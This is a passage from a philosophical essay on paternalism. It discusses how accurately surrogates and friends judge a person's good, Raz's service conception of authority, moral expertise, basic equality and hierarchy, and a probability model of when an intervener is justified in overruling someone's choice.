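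That is a poor result for surrogates, who often live with the patient. If the only options are to accept a treatment or refuse it, a coin toss would predict the patient's choice correctly 50 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of patients would accept the treatment, a stranger who always guessed "accept" would be right 70 per cent of the time. Surrogates also tend to mistake their own preferences for the patient's.

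Some of the error in surrogates' predictions arises because patients are often unsure what they want, and a surrogate can't predict a choice that the patient hasn't made. When Danis and colleagues (1994) included "don't know" among the possible answers, 12 per cent of patients gave it to every question. The surrogates' task in these studies was also easier than knowing a person's good, since they only had to guess what the patient would say.

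Economists have found the same habit of projection in people who interfere with someone able to choose. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) let interveners decide which options another person would have when choosing between earlier and later payments. According to Grossmann's summary, interveners removed impatient options to enforce a minimum of patience. The interveners tended to steer people towards what they would choose themselves, which is called projective paternalism, though they usually left some room for choice.

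Grossmann's two experiments separate the decision to intervene from the decision about what to impose. Choosers faced a sure €15 or a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of €20 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Interveners knew these odds, could let the chooser decide or impose either option, and earned the same whatever happened. In the first experiment, with 300 students, Grossmann varied how many trial runs of the gamble the chooser would see beforehand, and interveners stepped in less often when the chooser would see more. In the second, with 600 participants, 22 per cent intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8 per cent when the chooser knew them exactly.

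Mill would have approved of that pattern, since he let the bystander seize the walker only because the walker didn't know the bridge was unsafe. He would have been less pleased that interveners who preferred the sure money themselves were about 26 percentage points more likely to impose it, even after Grossmann controlled for what they thought other people would choose. Compared with interveners who preferred the gamble, they also overestimated how many people shared their preference.

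Grossmann then told interveners which option an uninformed chooser would have picked with full information. This helped less than one might expect. Of 23 interveners who liked the gamble and knew that the chooser did too, 11 imposed the sure money anyway. When both preferred the sure money, 43 of 54 interveners imposed it. These are small groups of students playing for small sums, although the difference between them is statistically significant. Grossmann suggests that people see the sure option as uncontroversial to impose, perhaps because nobody can regret it. The interveners in this condition knew better than the chooser, since they had both the odds and the chooser's informed preference, but many still imposed something else.

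### Does closer knowledge make paternalism less wrong?

If a spouse did know more than a stranger, the spouse's interference might be easier to justify. Bengtson and Midtgaard agree that an intervention must benefit the person to be justifiable at all, and that someone who knows the person well is more likely to provide that benefit. But they deny that this makes paternalism less wrong in intimate relationships as such.

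Their first reason is that the person closest to someone may not know the most about the matter at hand. A therapist, a doctor or a lawyer may know more about it than a partner does, and so might a stranger with a good enough algorithm. If knowledge is what counts, their knowledge should count too.

Secondly, being close to someone may make it harder to judge what is good for them. Bengtson and Midtgaard cite experiments by Mengarelli and colleagues and by Andersson and colleagues (both 2014), in which people showed less loss aversion when choosing for someone else than when choosing for themselves. Loss aversion means minding a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. A stranger might therefore judge better than a wife who dreads the same loss as her husband. The evidence is mixed, though. Grossmann's interveners leaned towards the safe option when choosing for others, which Grossmann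 notes conflicts with earlier findings that people take more risks on others' behalf. In any case, a less loss-averse choice is better only if the person's dislike of losses was a mistake.

Their third reason is that someone may need stronger evidence to justify thinking badly of a friend than of an acquaintance, because we expect friends to think well of us. Someone who acts on the belief that a friend can't be left alone with a bowl of sweets also risks a valuable friendship. So a friend's extra knowledge may be no more than the relationship requires. Bengtson and Midtgaard imagine a woman who has often told a friend about her weakness for men who break her heart. The friend intercepts a message from the latest one. The woman could admit that the friend is right about her record and still be furious, because it is her love life.

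The first reason seems the strongest, and it is compatible with the ordinary view. If spouses usually know more than ministries, their paternalism will usually be easier to justify, even though marriage itself adds nothing to the justification. The surrogate studies suggest that this advantage in knowledge is smaller than spouses tend to think.

### Where people know themselves best

To test whether people know themselves better than their friends do, researchers need a measure of the person that comes from neither. Earlier studies that used people's own diaries or reports as the measure found self-ratings more accurate, as one would expect. Studies that observed people in a laboratory mostly found other people's ratings more accurate. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reports that in one such study (Kolar, Funder and Colvin, 1996), acquaintances' ratings had an average correlation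 of 0.44 with observed behaviour, against 0.28 for self-ratings. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) But people may not behave in a laboratory as they do at home.

The psychologist Simine Vazire and her coauthor Mehl had participants spend four days wearing a small recorder that switched itself on and off. They compared the recordings with how the participants, and their closest friends and relatives, had said the participants usually behaved. The two sets of ratings were about equally accurate overall. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire adds that they were accurate about different things. Participants were better judges of how much they argued, while the people close to them were better judges of how often they went to class.

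Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, tested the explanation that such differences arise because people are better judges of their own traits when these are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, while others are better judges of traits that are flattering or painful to have, such as intelligence. Each of the 165 participants rated themselves and received ratings from four friends and up to four strangers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), participants then took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders watched the speeches for signs of nerves.

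Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, but less accurate for intelligence and creativity. For talkativeness and assertiveness, self-ratings, friends' ratings and strangers' ratings were about equally accurate.

People judge their own intelligence badly, but vanity doesn't explain why. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that people's ratings of themselves were often less flattering than ratings by those close to them. Some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so self-ratings bore almost no relation to their actual intelligence. Friends' ratings were too high, but they were higher for people who really were more intelligent. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 people, likewise found that people rate their own personalities about as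 favourably as others rate them.

In research on specific abilities, people are not always the best judges of themselves. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises a series of studies in which other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence better than that person did. People were the better judges of how well they understood themselves and got on with others, and self-ratings and others' ratings of numerical ability were both at least fairly accurate. In *Love isn't blind*, Manis (2022) reports a study of couples in which partners judged people's abilities about as accurately as those people did themselves.

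Some of what other people notice bears directly on health. Vazire and Mehl describe research by Rohrbaugh and colleagues (2004) on patients with heart failure. Spouses' ratings of how well the patients could cope helped predict who would survive the next four years, even after accounting for the patients' own ratings. A spouse who thinks a patient is managing badly may have noticed something the patient hasn't admitted.

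People know how they feel now much better than how they will feel later. Vazire lists false predictions about what will make us happy among the ordinary failures of self-knowledge. In a study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), students predicted how happy they would be in each residence a university lottery might assign them to. They expected the residence to matter a great deal, but once they had moved in, it made little difference. An outsider who knew nothing about a particular student but guessed that people get used to where they live would have predicted better. Mill's second step is weakest here, because many choices that matter for a person's good, such as a career or a marriage, depend on feelings the person hasn't had yet.

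None of these studies measured anyone's good. Researchers can check a self-rating of intelligence against a test, but they have no test for whether thirty more years with cigarettes are better than forty without. On that question, neither the smoker's view nor the friend's has a proven advantage. The smoker knows best how strong the craving is and how much each cigarette helps. But the friend may well be better at predicting whether tonight's resolution will last, much as the students' friends were better at predicting who would turn up to class.

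## In what sense can one person be intellectually or morally superior to another?

"Superior" can mean better on one matter, a better judge overall, or higher in moral status, as people once thought a lord was to a serf. A friend who correctly predicts that a smoker's resolution to quit will soon fail is better than the smoker on that matter, but may judge most other things worse. Even a friend who judged everything better would not obviously count for more as a person.

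If the friend judges better than the smoker on every matter, the friend is the better judge overall. Such cases are probably rare, as Vazire's comparison of self-ratings with friends' ratings suggested. If the friend is shrewder about money and the smoker about people, ranking them is harder, because it requires deciding how much each skill matters, and that depends on which decisions the two of them will face.

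### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* sets out his conditions. The main one, the normal justification thesis, is that a person would conform better to the reasons that apply to them anyway by intending to follow the authority's directives than by not doing so. A further condition, often called the independence condition, is that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself.

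Suppose a pharmacist draws up a schedule of progressively weaker patches for a smoker who is coming off nicotine. The smoker already had reasons to avoid relapse and side effects, but left alone would cut down too fast on good days and give up on bad ones. If following the schedule works better, and if nobody much minds who picks the patches, the smoker is obliged to follow it.

Raz thinks that a binding directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons. He calls it an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however good those are. Some arithmetic can make this seem less extreme. Suppose the only choice each day is whether to step down a dose, the pharmacist is right nine times in ten and the smoker six, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 days in every 100, and the pharmacist will be right on 36 of those and the smoker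 on six. A smoker who treats the schedule as one more opinion to weigh will sometimes overrule it, and will usually be wrong to do so unless they can identify those six days. The smoker may still act on reasons that support following the schedule, such as the weaker patch itching less.

This kind of authority is narrow. The pharmacist has it over patches but not over whom the smoker should marry, and may have none over a customer who is a nicotine researcher. It also does not imply that the pharmacist has better judgment in general, let alone a higher status. An aunt with a remarkable record as a matchmaker may well fail the independence condition, since most people think it matters that they choose their own spouse, even if they choose a little worse.

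Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani challenges the account on this point in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The account is vulnerable here because the smoker needs some way to assess both the pharmacist's judgment and their own to know that the pharmacist's is better, and a person who is bad at judging doses may also be bad at judging pharmacists. Raz's defenders can point to indirect evidence, such as a professional register or the experience of other customers. This works for pharmacists, but less well for a legislature that issues hundreds of rules on unrelated subjects and is probably good at only some of them.

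A different worry is that following instructions can be wise without being owed to anyone. A client who ignores an excellent accountant is foolish, but hasn't disobeyed. This distinction matters even more for paternalism, because the friend who hides the cigarettes doesn't give any instructions. If the friend passed Raz's test, that would show that the smoker had good reason to do what the friend said, but not what the friend may do when the smoker refuses.

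### Knowing the subject and knowing the person

Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, applies Raz's idea to knowledge and asks who may interfere with another person's inquiry for that person's intellectual good. Alvin Goldman argued in 1991 that we need grounds for thinking the intervener is an expert, someone who has true answers to the core questions of a field or can find them. Croce replies that knowing a field is not enough to know what another person needs.

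In his example, an eminent and absent-minded mathematician advises her student to work through a famous solved problem as if it were still open, so that he will understand it fully. A week later she finds him at his desk doing this. Having forgotten her own advice, she tells him the correct solution before he can speak.

Emma, by contrast, has no special expertise. She and Frank have both recruited staff for decades, and she has noticed that he has become biased against female applicants. She gives him two hundred anonymized CVs, asks him to pick the best forty, and reveals who the applicants are only when he has finished. Croce thinks she acts well because she has seen how Frank's judgment is going wrong.

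So Croce turns from experts to epistemic authorities. An epistemic authority is, in general, someone whose judgment on a matter another person does better to rely on than their own. For Croce, an authority is better placed than a particular person on some matter and is also sensitive to what that person needs in order to learn. An authority need not be an expert, and Croce says he could be one for his mother on the history of Scotland just by knowing a few of the main battles, since she knows none.

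Croce does not think this is enough to justify interfering. An authority can help someone reach an intellectual goal, but an intervener has to work out what would be best for that person and whether anything else counts against it. Suppose Frank is suspicious of his colleagues and will stop trusting Emma once he sees the blank CVs. Emma is still right about his bias, but Croce thinks she should not interfere in that case. His "virtuous paternalist interferer" must be better placed than the other person, must reach the decision to interfere through competence rather than luck, and must use a wide range of abilities for attending to others, including empathy and practical wisdom.

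Someone might object that Emma isn't superior to Frank, since they are equally good recruiters. Croce answers that superiority can be "very local", and that Emma need only lack a bias that Frank has. This saves the superiority requirement by making it easy to meet. Nearly every successful intervener has noticed something the other person missed, and Frank may notice one of Emma's blind spots next week. Croce's account is also somewhat circular, because he describes his ideal intervener as able to help "when permitted by the balance of reasons". That describes someone who intervenes correctly more than it helps anyone identify such a person.

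The contrast with experts still seems sound, and it applies to conduct as well as inquiry. A chest consultant knows far more about smoke than the friend, but may not know that the smoker always relapses after phoning a brother. Croce thinks a ministry or a hospital could also have the right abilities, provided the people who design its procedures have them. He concedes that the weighing gets more complicated as more people are affected.

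### Superiority about values

The smoker and the pharmacist agree about what would count as success, but Ben-Moshe's distinction between internal and external paternalism applies when the two sides disagree about that. His main case is Mr R., a 42-year-old rider who was paralysed from the neck down by a fall and will need a ventilator for life. A few days after the accident, with his mind unimpaired, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition.

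An intern who wants to refuse the request thinks Mr R. is mistaken by the standard of Mr R.'s own long-held values, which makes this internal paternalism. A doctor who transfuses an unwilling Jehovah's Witness because society regards the patient's religious beliefs as mistaken applies an external standard. The internal standard may be the person's "true self", inferred mostly from what they valued in the past, or their "ideal self", roughly the same person with more imagination and fewer contradictions.

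Ben-Moshe's second test is whether the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. Mr R. might, after talking with his wife and doctors. If only a blow to the head or some sort of conversion could make him accept it, the standard is external to him in this second sense, even if it came from his own deeper values. Paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard passes both tests. If Mr R. talks it through over a long period and still wants to die, Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

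A patient might reasonably ask why he should mind obeying an improved version of himself less than obeying a stranger. Ben-Moshe answers that the patient could, in principle, reach the improved version's conclusion on his own. That is a good answer if true, but at the time of the interference only the intervener vouches for it. Ben-Moshe warns that interveners may be projecting their own values, as some of Grossmann's interveners seem to have done over a much simpler choice.

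The intern claims to know only what one man values. Medical training contributes little to that knowledge, and Mr R.'s wife probably has more of it than any consultant. The doctor who overrules the Jehovah's Witness has to make a much stronger claim, that some people know better than others what is worth valuing in anyone's life.

### Moral experts

The philosopher Sarah McGrath, the guest on biounethical's *Are there moral experts*, holds that moral expertise is in principle no more suspect than other kinds. There is a simple argument for this. Most of us think we answer a hard moral question better after a week of reading, talking and checking the facts than we do on the spot. If that preparation makes us more reliable, someone who has prepared more than we have should be more reliable than we are. But moral philosophers spend their careers preparing and still disagree with one another,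 which casts some doubt on whether the preparation leads to the truth.

Cholbi argues that moral experts must know moral theory. If utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being) is correct, an expert must accept it and rely on it when giving advice. The same goes for Kant's theory if that is the correct one. It seems to follow that a grandmother who always gives excellent advice but has no theory isn't an expert, and that at most one of the rival schools of philosophers contains any experts.

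McGrath thinks the special difficulty with moral expertise is identifying the experts. Someone who knows nothing about plumbing can tell a good plumber from a bad one by whether the leak stops. Moral advice has no obvious equivalent test. To check whether an adviser was right, a person has to judge the moral question, and anyone who could do that reliably would have less need of an adviser. Cholbi's requirement makes experts even harder to identify, because the novice would first have to find out which theory is true.

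A person can have some evidence that someone else has better moral judgment without relying on a theory of ethics. For example, they may notice that they have often disagreed with their sister about how to treat people and later come to think she was right. This assumes that their later opinions are better than their earlier ones and are not just the result of spending years with her.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should defer to a moral expert once they have found one. Alison Hills, the best-known opponent of deference, argues that someone who avoids cruelty only because a reliable person told them to may do the right thing but doesn't understand why it is right, and that this understanding is a large part of being a good person. David Enoch, the best-known defender, grants in *Moral Deference* that there is something "fishy" about deferring. But he argues that we must,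 other things being equal, minimise the risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires deference. Suppose someone is deciding whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, and their sister has the better record on such questions. Relying on their own opinion instead of the sister's would create a greater risk of wronging the friend.

Enoch's argument looks stronger where other people would suffer from a mistake. In cases of paternalism, the person who might choose badly is also the one who would suffer, so they wrong nobody else by relying on their own judgment. Moral expertise is also only indirectly relevant to paternalism, because someone may be very good at judging what we owe to others but no good at judging whether a particular smoker should value ten more years of life above cigarettes. And someone who intervenes without the person's consent hasn't waited for that person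 to defer to them.

### From better judgment to higher rank

In LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina is better than Ursula at deciding where to study, and Ursula may well admit it. Ursula can call Tina her "educational superior" without granting that Tina is her moral superior and therefore entitled to guide her choices. Turner reports that Jonathan Quong thinks interveners deny people's equal status by claiming this kind of moral superiority. For much of history, influential thinkers saw nothing wrong with denying that people have equal status.

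Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people have enough reason to follow another person's reasoning but not enough to govern themselves. He thought they were slaves by nature and better off with a master. He also held that a woman can deliberate but her deliberation lacks authority, and that a child's is immature. But a difference in overall judgment, even if it existed, would not justify owning another human being. Someone who could not manage their own affairs would need a guardian, and a guardian has to act for the ward's benefit. Aristotle himself says later in the book that a master rules mainly for his own good and only incidentally for the slave's.

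John Stuart Mill rejected this kind of argument when men used it about women. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he asked whether there had ever been a domination that did not seem natural to those who held it. But he had spent thirty-five years working for the East India Company, and *On Liberty* limits its principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". That excludes children and what Mill called backward states of society, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed to improve people and succeeded.

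Unlike Aristotle's exclusion, Mill's lasts only until people can improve through free and equal discussion. But he applied it to whole peoples, whose members must have differed from one another at least as much as Englishmen did, and he let their rulers decide when it should end. His own case against paternalism counts heavily against this exclusion. If a neighbour has too little interest in a person's good, and too little knowledge of it, a clerk in London governing Bengal has less of both. Mill partly recognised this, and wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that foreigners govern a country only with great difficulty and very imperfectly.

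Excluding children is much easier to defend, and their case shows that someone can have worse judgment overall without having a lower status. Parents may overrule a four-year-old about bedtime, but the child's broken arm matters as much as a parent's would.

### Equality above a minimum

If people differ in every ability that seems to matter, it is not obvious what makes them equals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested that people are equals because they each have, to at least a minimum degree, a sense of justice and the capacity to form a view of their own good. He called this a range property and compared it to being inside a circle. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre, but all are equally inside it. In the same way, on Rawls's view, people who have both capacities to the minimum degree are equals, even if some have them to a greater degree.

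Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, calls the problem that the range property is meant to solve the "variations objection". If humans have the property that gives them moral status to unequal degrees, why treat them as equals? With a range property, what matters is whether someone has it, not to what degree. But a critic can ask why reaching the threshold should matter so much when differences above it don't matter at all. A car insurer, for example, cares how well people drive, not only whether they passed their driving test.

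Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, argues that once people meet a minimum level of ability, we respect them as equals by declining to measure how capable they are. He calls this "opacity respect" because it treats people as "opaque" and attends only to their outward features as agents. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that this doesn't require pretending that the differences don't exist. Societies construct equal status, and he argues that they ought to make it depend on meeting the minimum and not directly on the underlying abilities.

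*The Problem of Basic Equality* argues that defenders of the range property confuse two kinds of yes-or-no property, both defined in terms of things that come in degrees, and that their approach fails once the two are separated. Carter's reply about social construction helps only if we already have a good reason to base status on meeting the minimum, so it depends heavily on whether measuring people is disrespectful.

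Assessing other people's abilities is sometimes clearly acceptable, as when teachers mark essays or conductors audition violinists. Christopher Nathan has objected that Carter's view threatens to forbid such assessments. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers with a "twofold" account. Individuals owe each other opacity only about the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state owes it about certain other capacities as well. On this account, whether the friend may assess the smoker's willpower depends on whether willpower is one of those basic capacities or a further ability, like arithmetic.

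Opacity respect favours government policies that treat everyone alike. A cigarette tax does not require officials to assess anyone's self-control, whereas a smoking permit for people who pass a test of self-control would. But the planner's difficulty with the tax was that it treated smokers with very different weaknesses alike. An official who measured each smoker's weaknesses would know better what each one needed, but on Carter's view would probably respect them less.

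### Standing beneath someone

A ministry could measure nobody and still hold far more power over its citizens than any of them holds over it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks this is a problem in itself. In *The Pecking Order*, an essay introducing his book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) proposes that there is "a distinctive objection to being set beneath another in a social hierarchy". In the book, Kolodny (2023) counts objections to paternalism among the familiar ideas that we need this objection to explain.

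Kolodny argues by elimination. We can ask others to make our lives better, and we can object when they invade our bodies or perhaps our property. He then imagines an ideal state that makes everyone's life as good as they could ask and uses force only in justified defence. Most people think such a state would still have to justify itself to those it rules. Since it neither neglects nor invades anyone, Kolodny concludes that the remaining complaint is about hierarchy, because the state is just "other people" who have inescapable power over us.

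Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, explains that hierarchies consist of inequalities in power, authority or regard. Superior ability is not one of these, so a grandmaster's skill at chess does not place her above the people she beats in a hierarchy. Regard means favourable treatment such as courtesy and concern, and Kolodny is troubled by differences in regard that are unmerited. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a law that announces harsher punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, although both punishments deter equally well. The law ranks white people above black people without giving white people any extra power or safety.

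Many inequalities of power are harmless because of what Kolodny calls tempering factors. An inequality counts for less if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship. The friend who hides a packet of cigarettes has power over the smoker only for the few minutes it takes to buy another. A guardian who controls someone's money, home and medication for ten years has power that lasts far longer and covers much more of the person's life, and greater wisdom would not change that. Nobody can easily leave a state, so other factors have to temper its power, such as limits on officials' discretion and an equal say for citizens in how that power is used.

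In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) asks why hierarchy should be bad in itself. Kolodny can base our claim to better lives on our interest in flourishing, but he names no comparable interest behind the claim against inferiority. Sharp also finds it unclear why being in someone's power and receiving less regard than others should be two forms of a single wrong. Perhaps hierarchies are bad only because of their effects on people.

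Kolodny replies that the case is cumulative, and asks doubters to consider a series of convictions before they decide. Going through them shows how much we would have to give up if we rejected the claim, including common views about discrimination and corruption. It doesn't explain the claim, but explanations have to stop somewhere, and an interest in flourishing is not much easier to explain to someone who doubts that it matters.

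Republican philosophers, who understand freedom as having no master, explain the problem differently. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) restates their view that any domination reduces a person's freedom, no matter how much latitude the master allows. Being wise and kind does not stop someone from being a master. Wilson reports Kolodny's objection that the republican complaint about domination may be impossible to satisfy, because other people will always have some power to interfere with us.

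Interference that falls on only some people raises the question of status more sharply. In *Paternalistic Discrimination*, Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024) argue that policies such as health measures that apply only to poor citizens are disrespectful even when they do the poor good, because they deny some people a power over their own lives that everyone else keeps. But groups often face different risks. If poorer people are much more likely to fall ill from smoking, a government can protect them as well as everyone else only by restricting them more. Midtgaard and Pedersen allow that the restriction may still sometimes be justified.

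## How much better, if at all, must the intervener know?

An intervener can be the better judge of a particular matter without ranking above the other person. Simple arithmetic shows that the intervener must be the better judge if both possible mistakes are equally bad. In that case, a friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes but is no more likely than the smoker to be right only replaces one guess with another. If one mistake is worse than the other, even a worse judge may be right to interfere. A better judge may still have to hold back when overruling someone is itself harmful.

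### A model of disagreement

In a hypothetical model, a person has two options, each equally likely to be the better one for them. The person picks the better option with probability p, and the intervener would pick it with probability q. Their errors are independent, so learning that one of them is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is.

They can disagree in two ways. The intervener is right and the person wrong with probability q(1 − p), and the person is right and the intervener wrong with probability p(1 − q). When they disagree, the intervener is therefore right with probability

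q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This exceeds one half exactly when q exceeds p. If both mistakes are equally bad and overruling someone does no harm in itself, an intervener should act only if they are the better judge. The pharmacist easily met that condition, having been right about nicotine patches nine times in ten, while the smoker was right six times in ten.

### When the worse judge should step in

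Suppose a walker wants to cross a footbridge that a bystander thinks is unsafe. The walker is right about bridges 80 per cent of the time and the bystander only 70 per cent, so p is 0.8 and q is 0.7. Given that they disagree, the chance that the bystander is right is 0.14 divided by 0.38, or about 0.37, so the bridge is probably safe.

But crossing an unsafe bridge would be a loss of 100 for the walker, whereas an unnecessary detour would be a loss of only 1. Letting the walker cross has an expected loss of about 37, and stopping them has an expected loss of about 0.63, so the bystander should stop the walker even though the walker is probably right. For the same reason, people put up with smoke alarms that go off when toast burns.

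With stakes this unequal, though, the bystander's opinion hardly matters. Stopping the walker is worthwhile whenever the chance that the bridge is unsafe is above 1 in 101. The walker is wrong one time in five, so a bystander with no opinion should stop them. A bystander who agrees that the bridge is safe should stop them too, because about one in ten bridges that both call safe is unsafe.

A walker who knew their own error rate and accepted these costs would take the detour without help. One who sets out across the bridge anyway has overestimated their own judgment, hasn't noticed how far down the river is, or doesn't accept the costs. In the first two cases the bystander knows something better than the walker does, though not the state of the bridge. In the third, the bystander has weighed the risk in a way the walker rejects. The walker may be a doctor hurrying to a patient, for whom the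 detour costs far more than 1, or may be like the motorcyclist who thinks an unprotected ride is worth the danger. An intervener therefore need not judge the facts as well as the person does, but must have the costs roughly right, and the costs are part of what is good for the person.

### When the better judge should hold back

Suppose Ursula picks the better of two universities for herself 70 per cent of the time and Tina would pick it 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, Tina is right in about 63 per cent of cases. If the better university is worth 10 more to Ursula than the other, overruling Ursula has a 0.63 probability of gaining her 10 and a 0.37 probability of losing her 10, so the expected gain is about 2.6.

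Ursula would probably rather choose her own university. If losing the choice makes her worse off by 5, through resentment or missed practice at making decisions, Tina should leave her alone, even though Tina knows better. With these figures, for intervening to be justified, Tina would have to be right in more than three-quarters of their disagreements, which means picking the better university more than 87.5 per cent of the time. If Ursula picked it 90 per cent of the time, Tina would need to pick it more than 96 per cent of the time.

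Nobody has measured the 5, and philosophers who oppose hard paternalism usually think the true number is very large. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) describes how Joel Feinberg changed his mind. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg gave a person's right to decide absolute priority over that person's good. In the model, this makes the penalty for overruling someone infinite, so no intervener is reliable enough. Two years later, Feinberg conceded that a person's good always counts for something, though rarely if ever enough to justify overruling them.

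Pope defends hard paternalism when seven conditions are met. The harm must be significant, and the interference must be likely to succeed and must prevent more harm than it causes. There must be no less restrictive method that is morally preferable, and the interference must restrict the person no more than necessary. The person's interest in acting freely must be slight or irrational. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions are met.

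Only the condition about irrational interests seems to compare the intervener's judgment with the other person's, since anyone who calls another person's strong interest irrational seems to claim better judgment about it. To meet the other conditions, an intervener would have to be well informed about one harm and one remedy, but could have poor judgment about everything else.

### When both make the same mistakes

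Real people's errors are seldom independent. Tina and Ursula may have read the same misleading prospectus, or have the same weakness for old buildings.

If their errors are independent, then in every 100 decisions Tina is right where Ursula is wrong 24 times, and Ursula is right where Tina is wrong 14 times. Suppose instead that Ursula also makes every mistake Tina makes. Then they disagree only 10 times, and Tina is right every time. Her lead is 10 decisions in both cases, so the overlap doesn't change which of them is the better judge. But disagreements become rarer, and each one is a stronger sign that Tina is right. Overruling Ursula would then bring the full gain of 10, against a loss of 5.

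Overlapping errors also make agreement less reassuring. When the errors are independent, Tina and Ursula agree 62 times and are both wrong in six of those cases. When the errors overlap, they agree 90 times and are both wrong in 20 of them.

An intervener who is the worse judge can help only by catching some mistakes that the other person misses. If the bystander makes all of the walker's mistakes about bridges and some others, the walker is right whenever they disagree, and stopping the walker achieves nothing. Croce's recruiter Emma was no better at the job than her colleague Frank, but she could help him because she didn't share his bias against female applicants.

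### Interfering without being the better judge

So far, the intervener has had only two choices, to overrule the person or leave them alone. Often the intervener can instead delay the person briefly, as soft paternalists propose, to find out whether the person knows what they are doing. A bystander who stops Mill's walker only to ask about the bridge need not be good at judging bridges, provided the delay does little harm.

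The delay is justified only if the bystander then accepts the answer. In Grossmann's experiments, most interveners preferred to let choosers decide with full information. The minority who withheld information were more likely to impose an option, and they tended to think the chooser's mistakes would favour the option they themselves liked. About 3 per cent of participants seemed to withhold information to give themselves an excuse for intervening. Someone who keeps asking "Are you sure?" until the answer changes is doing something similar.

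A calmer friend of equal ability is a different case. Suppose two colleagues each handle a difficult email well 80 per cent of the time when calm and 60 per cent of the time when furious. If one of them is furious tonight and they disagree about what to send, the calm one is right about 73 per cent of the time. Next week they may change places, so neither is the better judge in general.

The calm colleague's advantage is a reason to hide the furious one's phone overnight, but not to write the reply. By morning the furious colleague will be back at 80 per cent, which is as good as the calm one could do, and can still make the decision personally. If the email has to go tonight, there is more of a case for taking over.

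People can also arrange in advance, as Odysseus did, for someone to overrule them. If a smoker has asked a friend not to give them cigarettes, the friend has to know what the smoker asked for and whether the situation is the one they both had in mind. The friend doesn't need a view on whether smoking is bad, because the smoker has already made that judgment.

People who ask to be restrained sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Suppose a smoker asks a friend to keep their cigarettes from them for a year, then learns that they have six weeks to live and asks for the packet back. The friend should surely hand it over, because the smoker wanted protection from cravings, not from a change of mind prompted by such news. In less dramatic cases, the friend needs some judgment to tell a change of mind from a lapse. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on a way out at the start, such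 as returning the packet 24 hours after the smoker asks for it.

Someone's past opinion doesn't count as prior consent. Mr R., the paralysed rider, had once told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, but he hadn't asked anyone to hold him to it. It also isn't enough that the person will probably approve afterwards. *Paternalistic Interventions* (Fernández Núñez, 2025) opens with a passage in which John Rawls warns against treating the prospect of later consent as a licence to attack someone's convictions and character. An intervention can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. A smoker who has gone five years without cigarettes may well be grateful, but so may someone whose captors have indoctrinated them.

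Fernández Núñez argues that justified paternalism always depends on some flaw in the person's deliberation. Fury, craving and not knowing that the bridge is unsafe are all such flaws, and in each case the intervener can do some good without being the better judge.

### Rules made for the average person

A government can rarely ask each person what they know or wait until everyone has calmed down. Fernández Núñez holds that paternalistic interventions also presuppose that the state knows better than the person. He admits that this will often be false, because states apply generalisations to whole categories of people, and those generalisations have exceptions.

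*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) gives the example of a minimum age for drawing a pension, which in the United States is 62. The rule stops some people from retiring too early out of shortsightedness, but it also hurts people with a good reason to stop working sooner, such as bad health.

Suppose the rule stops 100 people from retiring before 62. If it makes 80 of them better off by 2 units each and 20 of them worse off by 5 units each, it does 160 units of good and 100 of harm. The government does better on average than these people would, but worse than each of the 20 would. A rule can therefore do more good than harm even if its makers don't know better than some of the people it binds.

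Whether the 20 should be burdened because other people are shortsighted is partly a question of fairness. Some writers try to avoid that question by looking for rules that burden careful people very little. Manski and Sheshinski quote the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues, who recommended "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who make errors and do little or no harm to people who don't. The pension age in the example fails that test, although it might pass with an exemption for bad health. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, would allow paternalism that imposes small burdens and has large, fairly certain long-run benefits. He agrees with Rizzo and Whitman that the burdens on responsible people must be counted.

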